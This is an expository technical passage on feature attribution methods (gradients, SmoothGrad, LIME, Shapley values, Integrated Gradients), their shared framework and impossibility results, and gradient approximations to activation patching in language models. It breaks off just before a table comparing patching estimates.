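Such trade-offs exist between neighbourhoods that a user might reasonably choose. Take the weights $(12, 4)$ and $(12, 5)$, each with its best intercept. In a wide neighbourhood, with noise of $\sigma = 1$, the second set is slightly better, with a mean squared error of 36 rather than 37. In a narrow one, with $\sigma = 0.1$, its error is about four times as large, at 0.013 rather than 0.003.

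### Recovering a linear model

If $f$ is linear, then $d(f, \mathcal{H})$ is zero and the theorem does not apply, so one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues base a test called model recovery on this case. When the black-box model belongs to the class of simple models, a method should return exactly that model for at least one choice of its noise distribution.

For $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, $(3, 2)$, and pass. The other five methods return the weights times the input, $(6, 6)$, and fail.

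The five fail because their simple model takes the mask as its input, while $f$ takes the feature values. Feeding the changed copy $x_\xi$ to both models removes this mismatch. Gradient × Input then becomes the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients loses its factor of $x_i$. With the same change, the three masking methods recover linear models but still fail on some nonlinear ones. For example, the output of $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ at $x = 1$ is zero whether the mask keeps the feature or removes it, so a masking method cannot distinguish this function from a constant zero.

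Han and colleagues therefore recommend the three additive methods or the repaired gradient methods for continuous features, and the masking methods for binary features. They recommend none of the eight for discrete features with more than two values, and suggest designing a new method instead.

The test favours one kind of answer by definition. Both $(3, 2)$ and $(6, 6)$ describe the linear model exactly. The first gives the effect of raising each feature by one unit, and the second gives how much each feature adds to the score. An applicant who wants to know why her credit score is 12 points above zero needs the second. So failing model recovery is a good reason not to read a method's scores as slopes, but not a reason to discard the method.

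### Tests on health and credit data

Han and colleagues checked the framework on two datasets. The World Health Organization dataset has 2,938 observations of countries between 2000 and 2015, and the models use 20 features to predict life expectancy. The home equity credit (HELOC) dataset has 9,871 applications, and the models use 24 features to predict whether the applicant will avoid falling 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, then explained their predictions for 100 random test points.

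In the first experiment, they computed explanations for every method except C-LIME in two ways: with Captum, a standard software library, and by solving the fitting problem numerically. They used 1,000 changed copies for each method that lets the user set the number. The two versions of each method gave very similar results. The methods also formed two clusters, one with SmoothGrad and the plain gradient and the other with the remaining five.

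The second experiment tested model recovery on the regressions. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient returned the model's weights, and the other five returned weights times input. Both results follow from short proofs, so these two experiments mainly check the software.

The third experiment has more practical importance. It measured how much the prediction moved when the features with the lowest scores in each explanation were changed. The movement should be small if the explanation is good, because those features shouldn't matter. The five methods that multiply by a mask did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added. The results were the same when the features with the highest scores were changed instead, where a good explanation should produce large movements.

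Each group of methods did best on the test that used its own kind of perturbation, so choosing to rank explanation methods by deleting features largely determines which group will come first. Many published benchmarks also delete features, so the same caution applies to their rankings.

The experiments are less informative about large models. On the credit data, the networks reached 75% accuracy and the logistic regression 74%, so the networks may have been close to linear. In that case, the methods within a cluster would agree almost automatically.

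### Infidelity

Three years earlier, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had already derived several of the same methods from one loss. They subtract a random perturbation $I$ from the input and ask whether the attribution $\phi$ predicts the resulting drop in output:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I \Bigl[ \bigl( I \cdot \phi - ( f(x) - f(x - I) ) \bigr)^2 \Bigr].$$

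Minimising this is another least-squares problem, with the condition $\mathbb{E}[I I^\top] \, \phi = \mathbb{E}[I \, (f(x) - f(x - I))]$. The drop in output equals $I \cdot \bar{\nabla} f(I)$, where $\bar{\nabla} f(I)$ is the average gradient along the line from $x - I$ to $x$. Substituting it gives the optimal explanation:

$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}[I I^\top]^{-1} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[ I I^\top \, \bar{\nabla} f(I) \bigr].$$

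The optimum therefore integrates gradients along a line, as Integrated Gradients does, and averages the results over many random lines, as SmoothGrad averages gradients over many random points. The matrix $I I^\top$ gives larger perturbations more weight.

Different perturbations lead to known methods. Tiny changes to one feature at a time give the plain gradient, removing one feature at a time gives occlusion, and random masks with Shapley weights give the Shapley value. Occlusion and the Shapley value also need a final multiplication by the input. Gaussian noise gives the C-LIME weights. If the only perturbation is the full difference between input and baseline, every attribution that adds up to $f(x) - f(x')$ is optimal, so infidelity does not single out Integrated Gradients. Han and colleagues improve on this with gradient matching, which does single it out.

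Infidelity can also score attributions from other methods, but the ranking again depends on the perturbations. In the running example, if the perturbations remove one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0, the Shapley value 36 and Integrated Gradients 40. If they remove both features together, occlusion has an infidelity of 144 and the other two have 0.

Even with the perturbations fixed, the optimal attribution depends on how the fit's intercept is constrained. Infidelity forces the fit to be exact at the input, whereas LIME without an intercept forces a prediction of zero at the baseline. With all four masks equally likely, the optimal attribution is $(8, 8)$ for Infidelity, $(4, 4)$ for LIME without an intercept, and $(6, 6)$ with a free intercept.

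Yeh and colleagues also use the loss to design explanations. They argue that deleting scattered pixels removes little information because the surrounding pixels reveal most of what was there. So they propose deleting random square patches.

### Explaining by removing features

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, classify a different set of 26 methods by how each one removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP can differ only in how they summarise influence, for instance when all three replace features with zero and examine one prediction.

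The second choice extends the framework beyond single predictions. A permutation test, for example, removes a feature by shuffling its values across the dataset, then measures how much the loss over the whole dataset increases. Covert and colleagues mixed the three choices to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

Covert and colleagues' framework covers more masking methods than local function approximation does, but its main omission is gradients, and it doesn't explain how masks relate to them. Covert and colleagues mention gradients as infinitesimal perturbations, but an infinitesimal change doesn't remove a feature.

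### Methods outside the framework

Several popular methods are not instances of local function approximation. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass scores backwards through a network using modified rules in place of ordinary derivatives. As a result, two networks that compute the same function with different internal layers can receive different attributions. A method that depends only on the function $f$ would give both networks the same attributions, so no choice of neighbourhood and loss will reproduce DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation. The taxonomy by Sarpong and Commey includes such methods because it treats the rule for passing scores backwards as a separate choice.

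Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from the gradients at a late layer of an image network, and the related methods Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad. They cite theoretical work according to which these heatmaps may not depend on the model's decision rule. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet fail for a similar reason. Methods that report only the absolute value of the gradient cannot recover a negative weight.

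### Measured disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant different top features, a different order of features or different signs. Almost all thought raw scores could not be compared between methods.

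Krishna and colleagues then turned these criteria into six metrics and applied them to six methods: the four main gradient methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. On COMPAS, a dataset with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. This pattern held for every metric and model they tried, and it generally held on German credit data too.

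Local function approximation explains this result well. The first group measures slopes per unit of the feature and the second per unit of the mask, so a feature with a steep slope and a small value ranks high in the first group and low in the second. But Han and colleagues already knew of the disagreement study, which shares two authors with their paper, so the explanation came after the fact.

Results on text are harder to explain with the framework. For a classifier of news articles, Integrated Gradients had a higher rank correlation with the other gradient methods than with LIME or KernelSHAP, although it had clustered with those two in the framework's experiments on health data. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. These results are consistent with the framework, because the methods use different neighbourhoods, but the framework did not predict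 them.

On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One might expect the first pair to agree, because both methods use the same masks with different weights. The two correlations are not directly comparable, because the first pair scored image segments and the second scored individual pixels.

Explanations from one method can also disagree when only the neighbourhood changes. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, explained a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. They varied the size and shape of the hidden patches and the values that replaced them, and some of the maps contradicted each other. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, proved that a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared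 gradients can give contradictory explanations when $\sigma$ changes. Gradients amplify rapid fluctuations in the model's output and noise suppresses them, so each $\sigma$ emphasises fluctuations of a different width.

Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models with equivalent predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the explanations differed in at least one of the top three features. The method stays the same and $f$ changes, so this figure is not evidence that methods disagree. Two models can give the same prediction for an applicant and still respond differently when a method masks her income.

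### Choosing a neighbourhood

The framework explains why two methods disagree but not which one a user should believe. Han and colleagues advise choosing a method that suits the type of data and then the neighbourhood "most suitable in the given context". The user still has to decide which neighbourhood that is, which is the hardest part. Krishna and colleagues found that in 86% of responses, practitioners had only a rule of thumb or no answer for resolving such disagreements.

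Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a rule that automatically sets $\sigma$ to the noise level that extracts the most information about the model. They acknowledge that this information may not be what a person considers relevant. Such a rule makes results consistent between users, but it cannot account for what a particular user wants to find out.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that users should start from the task. They study methods that are linear in the model and whose scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, such as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. They prove that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any such method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

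A function of one variable shows how this can happen. For $f(x) = 4x - x^2$ at $x = 3$ with baseline 0, any such method must assign the only feature the whole difference, $f(3) - f(0) = 3$. The score is positive, yet raising $x$ slightly from 3 lowers the output. The score correctly describes the change in output as $x$ goes from 0 to 3, but it doesn't predict how the output changes near $x = 3$.

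Once the task is clearly defined, Bilodeau and colleagues find that running the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods. In the running example, a user who wants to know what happens if $x_1$ rises from 2 to 2.5 can compute $f(2.5, 3) = 18.75$, an increase of 6.75, whereas the plain gradient predicts an increase of 6. A loan applicant who asks whether paying off one debt would change the decision needs only one extra run of the model. If she wants to know which of many possible changes would help most, the developer can still fit a linear model, but should build the neighbourhood from changes she could make.

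## What each method assumes about the model and the data

Even after choosing a neighbourhood, a user relies on conditions that the model and the data may not meet. The most basic condition for gradient-based methods is that the slope at a point is informative.

### Flat slopes and jagged slopes

Decision trees and other step functions never meet this condition, and a differentiable model fails to meet it where its output has levelled off, or saturated. Suppose a credit model counts income $x_1$ only up to a cap:

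$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.1 \, x_2, \qquad x = (2, 1).$$

Income supplies 1 of the output of 1.1, yet the gradient is $(0, 0.1)$, which puts income last. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give $(1, 0.1)$ because they also use inputs below the cap. SmoothGrad's scores depend on the noise level. With $\sigma = 0.2$, almost no noisy copies have income below the cap, so income still scores about zero. With $\sigma = 1$, about 16% of the copies do, and the scores are $(0.16, 0.1)$.

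The slope is correctly zero, because earning more won't help an applicant whose income is above the cap. The zero is misleading only if someone concludes from it that income played no role.

Probabilities saturate too. If a model turns a score $s$ into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, the slopes of the two are related by

$$\nabla p = p (1 - p) \, \nabla s.$$

At $p = 0.9999$ this multiplies every slope by about 0.0001. The ranking of the features stays the same, but when a user compares gradients between applicants, the most confident predictions have the smallest gradients.

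A model's slope can also change sharply over short distances. A ReLU network can compute $x$ plus a small zigzag that moves between 0 and 0.01 in straight pieces 0.001 wide. Its output never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope is always either 11 or −9. Occlusion at $x = 1$ with a zero baseline gives 1 to within 0.01. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.01$ has an expected value of 1, but with 50 copies its standard error is 1.4. C-LIME on the same 50 copies has a standard error of 0.04, because the zigzag barely affects the outputs. SmoothGrad therefore needs over a thousand times as many copies as C-LIME to reach the same standard error, although it needed fewer for the smooth running example.

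This also happens in models other than ReLU networks. A ripple $\sin(\omega x)$ in any model's output has the slope $\omega \cos(\omega x)$, so taking the gradient multiplies the ripple's amplitude by $\omega$. Mehrpanah and colleagues offer this amplification as one reason why plain gradient maps look scattered and noisy.

### Scores that shift without changing a prediction

A classifier with several classes computes one score $s_i(x)$ per class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

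$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Explaining the score avoids the saturation of the probability, and much published work does so. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that the score's gradient can be changed arbitrarily without changing any probability. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score multiplies each exponential in the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of every score changes by $\nabla g$, and $g$ is arbitrary.

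A classifier with scores $s_A = 2x_1$ and $s_B = 0$ gives class A a probability of 0.88 at the input $(1, 1)$, and this probability depends only on $x_1$. Adding $5x_2$ to both scores doesn't change the probability, but it changes the gradient of $s_A$ from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 5)$.

Perturbation methods have the same weakness if they run on the same scores. Adding $g$ to $s_A$ also changes its occlusion explanation with a zero baseline from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 5)$. The same happens with any method that is linear in the model, including the Shapley value and LIME without its Lasso step, because the explanation of $s_A + g$ is the explanation of $s_A$ plus that of $g$. The weakness therefore comes from the choice of output, and it disappears if the user explains the probability or the difference between two classes' scores, since $g$ cancels in both. A model with a single output score, such as logistic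 regression, does not have the problem.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image network. After such an alteration, Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner of the picture instead of the football. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

That network was deliberately altered. Ordinary training doesn't directly control $g$, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities, yet the gradients of ordinary networks often highlight sensible parts of the image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because $e^{s_i(x)}$ can be read as an unnormalised estimate of how common the image $x$ is within class $i$, so the gradient of $s_i$ points towards more typical images of that class. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term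 that made this implicit estimate fit the data better. The gradient maps improved, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the estimate fit worse made the maps worse. If they are right, a map that highlights the dog may show what dog pictures look like rather than what the classifier uses to tell dogs from wolves.

The same reasoning applies to a popular test of attributions, which deletes pixels and measures the change in the score. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead. But using probabilities doesn't remove the jagged slopes described in the previous section. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the gradients of two models' losses can differ greatly even when the losses hardly differ.

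### Inputs unlike the training data

A masked input may resemble nothing in the training data. The model's output there is an extrapolation that nobody has checked.

Suppose that $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$, that both average zero, and that the model is $f = x_1$. We explain the input $(2, 2)$ with Shapley values. There are two common ways to fill in absent features:

- Marginal filling draws them from the training data without regard to the features that are present. If only $x_2$ is present, $x_1$ could be anything, so the average output is 0.
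- Conditional filling draws them from cases that match the features that are present. If $x_2 = 2$, then $x_1$ must be 2 as well, so the average output is 2.

In both cases the average output is 0 with no features and 2 with $x_1$ alone or with both features. Marginal filling gives $(2, 0)$ because the model never uses $x_2$, while conditional filling gives $(1, 1)$ because $x_2$ alone is enough to predict the output.

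The model $11x_1 - 10x_2$ makes the same predictions as $x_1$ on real data, where $x_1 = x_2$, so no test on real data can distinguish the two models. Conditional filling still gives $(1, 1)$ for the new model. Marginal filling gives $(22, -20)$ because it uses impossible inputs such as $(2, 0)$, where the new model outputs 22.

Neither conditional nor marginal filling suits every purpose. Conditional filling can mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcode, because it can credit postcode merely for correlating with income. With marginal filling, the auditor's result depends on how the model behaves for applicants who could not exist. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only if the features are independent, and that conditional filling requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. This estimate is difficult to make with many features,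 and the most common software for Shapley values uses marginal filling for convenience, according to Bilodeau and colleagues.

Gradients leave the data distribution as well. A partial derivative moves $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed, which never happens in this dataset, and so the gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(11, -10)$ between the two models. SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same numbers. What Gaussian noise does offer is a limit on the distance. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a noisy copy of $(2, 2)$ is typically about 0.1 from the nearest possible input, whereas $(2, 0)$ is 1.4 away. This helps if the model misbehaves only at some distance from the data, as in

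$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10 \max(|x_1 - x_2| - 1, \; 0).$$

Here SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives $(1, 0)$, as it does for $f = x_1$. Occlusion with a zero baseline gives $(-8, -10)$, instead of the $(2, 0)$ it gives for $f = x_1$.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of 15% of the pixel range, a typical setting for SmoothGrad, moves a 224 × 224 colour photograph a distance of about 58, while blackening half of a uniformly mid-grey image of that size moves it about 137. The noisy copy stays closer to the original, but few training photographs have grain on every pixel. Noise with the same correlations as the data would keep the copies closer to the data, but it would not divide the credit as conditional filling does, because C-LIME's weights would still equal the average gradient. If one feature is an exact copy of another, the covariance matrix of this noise is not invertible and the C-LIME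 weights are no longer unique.

A feature can be important to a model without being related to the quantity being predicted, though users sometimes assume otherwise. Suppose a thermometer reading $x_1 = y + n$ contains the true temperature $y$ plus an error $n$, and a second sensor records only the error, $x_2 = n$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly. The second sensor is unrelated to the temperature, but its gradient is −1. If $y$ and $n$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, the Shapley values at $(4, 3)$ are $(4, -3)$ with marginal filling and $(1.5, -0.5)$ with conditional filling. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables, and lists the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both kinds of Shapley value among the methods that assign them importance. These scores correctly show that the model uses the second sensor, but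 a doctor would be wrong to take a suppressor variable's score as evidence that the variable is related to a disease.

### The choice of baseline

In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 \, x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the choice of baseline changes the scores and can reverse the ranking:

| Baseline | Output to divide | Shapley value | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 12 | $(6, 6)$ | $(8, 4)$ |
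| $(1, 1)$ | 11 | $(6, 5)$ | $(6.33, 4.67)$ |
| $(2, 0)$ | 12 | $(0, 12)$ | $(0, 12)$ |

In the last row, $x_1$ scores zero because its value equals the baseline. One objection to Gradient × Input is that it always gives a black ball a score of zero. Every baseline method is open to the same objection for features whose value equals the baseline. If the baseline is the average applicant, income will score zero for anyone with an average income, however heavily the model relies on it.

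What a baseline of zero means also depends on how the data were recorded. To test this, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on handwritten digits with pixels between 0 and 1, reaching 98.3% accuracy. They then built a second network for the same images with pixels shifted to between −1 and 0. If the shift is $m$, a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gives the same output as before if only its bias changes, to $b - w \cdot m$. All weights, predictions and gradients stay the same.

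Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero produced different maps for the two networks. The plain gradient passed the test. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also passed, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the smallest pixel value in the dataset, which changes with the shift. SmoothGrad gets the same result as the method it averages. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the data by a picture of a chequered box, and the box appeared in the maps for every baseline they tried with Integrated Gradients.

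In the running example, if the dataset records $x_1 - 1$ and $x_2 - 1$, the input becomes $(1, 2)$ and the new zero is the old $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline then gives the second row of the table, and Gradient × Input changes from $(24, 12)$ to $(12, 8)$. A user who moves the baseline along with the data gets the old scores back. The chequered box causes trouble only because a uniformly black image does not move with it. The average training image does move with any constant shift, so it would pass. The test reveals when someone chose a baseline for its numerical value instead of its meaning, but a baseline that passes can still be inappropriate, as when an average face is used to represent the absence of a face.

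### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A sensible baseline does not get around Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that some attributions can be no better than guesses about the model's behaviour. The theorem appeared in its final form in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It fixes an input $x$, a feature $j$, a radius $\delta$ and a distribution of baselines, and has three conditions:

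- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- Some of the baselines have a value of feature $j$ that is more than $\delta$ away from $x_j$.
- The class of possible models is rich. It contains the functions that depend on feature $j$ in any way the user wants to test within the radius $\delta$, and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

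The user wants to decide between two candidate behaviours, $g_0$ and $g_1$, of the model as feature $j$ varies within the radius. For any rule that decides from the attribution alone,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid g_0) + P(\text{correct} \mid g_1) \leq 1,$$

where each probability is for the worst model with that behaviour. Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1.

A one-feature model illustrates the idea of the proof. Let the input be 3, the baseline 0 and the radius 1. Between 2 and 4, model A equals $x$, so it rises, and model B equals $6 - x$, so it falls. Both output 3 at the input, so completeness fixes their scores at $3 - f(0)$. We can choose any value for $f(0)$ and connect it to $f(2)$ with a straight line, which leaves the model unchanged near 3. If both models output 0 at the baseline, both get a score of 3. If model A instead outputs 10 at the baseline, its score becomes −7, although it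 still rises at the input.

The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline or marginal filling. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional filling but leave it to future work. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, LIME or occlusion, which are not complete. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata, which is a different and much broader claim.

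Its scope includes two practical questions. The first, recourse, is whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to improve the outcome. The second is whether a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affects the model's output at all.

A worst-case result does not show how often a method fails. Bilodeau and colleagues examine this using a simple family of models, $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is a standard normal random number and $n$ is at least 2. At $x = 1$, for certain baseline distributions, the score and the slope have different signs in 25% to 50% of the models.

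They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the network's response. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with Gaussian noise sometimes did much better. On images, all methods did about as well as guessing, but this test changed single pixels, so it gives little evidence about larger regions.

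The alternative they recommend is to run the model repeatedly, which comes with a guarantee if the model's steepness has a known limit. To find out whether a model reacts to a feature, a user draws random values for it and checks whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount. For ten pixels, an output change of 1% and a pixel change of 5%, they estimate that about 20,000 runs detect a reaction over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach is better for testing a specific suspicion than for an open-ended search.

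### Later work on what attributions can tell

Bilodeau and colleagues present the plain gradient as a method that can succeed where complete methods fail. They prove that it can be used to detect whether a model reacts to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. But they choose the neighbourhood separately for each model. For any fixed radius, some differentiable model is flat at the input and steep just beside it, and the gradient at the input doesn't reflect that steepness.

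*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) turns this into a general result. It starts with all the models that a user considers possible and that agree with the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows these candidates to a less complex set, where complexity means how well the set can fit random labels. For linear models, the gradient is informative because it leaves only one candidate. The gradient is uninformative if the models may have tiny ripples, because one can bend any candidate in a tiny region around the input until it has the required gradient, without changing its values at the points used to measure the fit. The gradient is also uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

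Their positive results show what a developer would have to add. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are limited, and Shapley values become informative if the trees are shallow. Alternatively, the developer can certify that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, current explanations are "meaningless" for audits. That seems too strong for ordinary use, because they assume the user knows only the class of functions, and training on real data seldom produces the worst case in that class. Gradients succeeded on some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tables, which suggests that those networks were fairly simple. But the worst case is the right one to consider when auditing a developer who might have built the model to mislead.

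*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. A stable ranking here is one that stays the same when the model is retrained with another random seed, not when the input changes. In the example where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, one training run might produce $f = x_1$ and the next $f = x_2$. The two models make the same predictions, but a faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for one and $x_2$ first for the other. If a bank names income as the main reason for a refusal, that reason may therefore depend on the random seed used in training.

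*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. This works well in the copy example, where the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets a score of 2 with either kind of filling, whether the model is $x_1$, $x_2$ or $11x_1 - 10x_2$. However, the group score doesn't show which of the two features the model uses.

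### Requirements by method

In Han and colleagues' framework, the neighbourhood used by each method largely determines where that method queries the model. The last two rows list the two ways of filling in absent features separately.

| Method | Needs gradients | Where it queries the model | Needs a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | yes | at the input | no |
| Gradient × Input | yes | at the input | zero, implicitly |
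| SmoothGrad | yes | at noisy copies around the input | no |
| C-LIME | no | at noisy copies around the input | no |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | on the line from baseline to input | yes |
| Occlusion | no | at the input and at copies with one feature replaced | yes |
| LIME | no | at copies with random sets of features replaced | yes |
| Shapley value or KernelSHAP, fixed baseline or marginal filling | no | at copies with sets of features replaced, often unlike the data | yes, one point or a sample of the data |
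| Shapley value, conditional filling | no | at copies filled in to resemble the data | no single point, but an estimate of how features depend on each other |

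## Gradient approximations to interventions in language models

A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Perturbation methods can delete or replace a token, but tokens cannot change by tiny amounts, so gradient methods need a workaround.

### Scoring the tokens of a prompt

Occlusion works on text much as it does on images. The user deletes or replaces one token, reruns the model and records how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. Deleting a token can make the sentence ungrammatical. ReAgent, one of the methods compared in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), substitutes plausible tokens instead, which keeps the text closer to the model's training data.

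Gradient methods differentiate the model's output with respect to a token's embedding, the vector of numbers that the model looks up for that token. This gives one slope for each number in the embedding. The slopes are then combined into a single score, for example by multiplying each slope by the matching number and adding up the products. The slopes describe how the output responds to a tiny change in the embedding, and the changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the embedding much more, so the slopes may not predict its effect.

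Recent comparisons don't show that one attribution method is clearly best. *ICE* (2026) found that the measured faithfulness of token attributions depends on how the test removes tokens, and that this holds across languages. It also compared gradients with attention weights, the weights a model puts on earlier tokens. Gradients scored higher than attention for LFM2 in French (73.4% vs. 59.6%) but slightly lower for Qwen in German (80.4% vs. 82.7%). *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares occlusion and gradients on six models, but with only seven prompts.

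Some tests also favour methods for reasons unrelated to how well they rank tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines tests that use each token's score as the probability of keeping it. Such a test keeps about 90% of the text for a method that scores every token at 0.9, but about 10% for one that scores every token at 0.1. The first method usually preserves the model's answer better, although neither ranks the tokens.

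### From activation patching to gradients

To learn how a model computes its answer, researchers score its internal components instead of tokens. The main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the neurons in the MLP layers between the attention layers.

A standard test is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should answer "Mary". A second prompt swaps the names, so the right answer is "John". Activation patching runs the model on both prompts, then reruns the first with one component's activation (its output) replaced by its value from the second. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops sharply, the component matters for choosing the name. Activation patching is occlusion applied to a component instead of an input feature, with the second prompt as the baseline.

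Write $a$ for the activation on the first prompt, $a + \delta$ for its value on the second, and $M$ for the output of interest, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The true effect of the patch is $\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2} \, \delta^\top H \delta + \dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, keeps only the first term:

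$$\Delta \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

This is Gradient × Input with the difference between two prompts in place of the input, which is why Zhang and colleagues list the two methods together.

Attribution patching is much faster than activation patching, which takes one run per component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass, because back-propagation computes the derivative for every component on its way to the input.

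The approximation has the same errors as Gradient × Input, which overstates the effect of removing $x_1$ by a factor of two in the running example. Transformers contain similar products, since an attention head multiplies a query by a key and computes both from the same input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an input of 3 is multiplied by weights 4 and 5, and the two results are multiplied together to give $12 \cdot 15 = 180$. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but gradient times difference predicts 360.

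### A saturated sigmoid

Much larger errors occur when the output has levelled off. Suppose $M(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$, the sigmoid function, and the patch moves $a$ from 6 to −6. The output falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of 0.995. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.030 over the distance of 12, which is 34 times too small. Starting from −6 gives an equally large error, because the slope there is the same.

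Integrating the slope along the way recovers the true change:

$$\int_{-6}^{6} M'(a) \, da = M(6) - M(-6) = 0.995.$$

In practice a few points are enough. Dividing the path into ten equal steps and using the slope at the middle of each gives 0.9953. Adding the second-order Taylor term at $a = 6$ instead raises the prediction only from 0.030 to 0.206.

The gradient approximation can also overestimate the effect of a patch. If the patch moves $a$ from 0 to −6, the output falls by 0.498, but the slope at 0 predicts a fall of 1.5.

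Attention heads contain this curve because they turn scores into weights with the softmax function. Kramár and colleagues note that when only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its score. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token is in the flat region, so attribution patching can miss the keys and queries responsible.

### How well the estimates match real patches

Early results were mixed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the two kinds of score for edges, the connections between components. The correlation was fairly weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and attribution patching overestimated the effects by a factor of about two.

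*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation on 100 pairs of IOI prompts for eight models, four of which are in the table. The first number in each cell is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP, the paper's replacement for it. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

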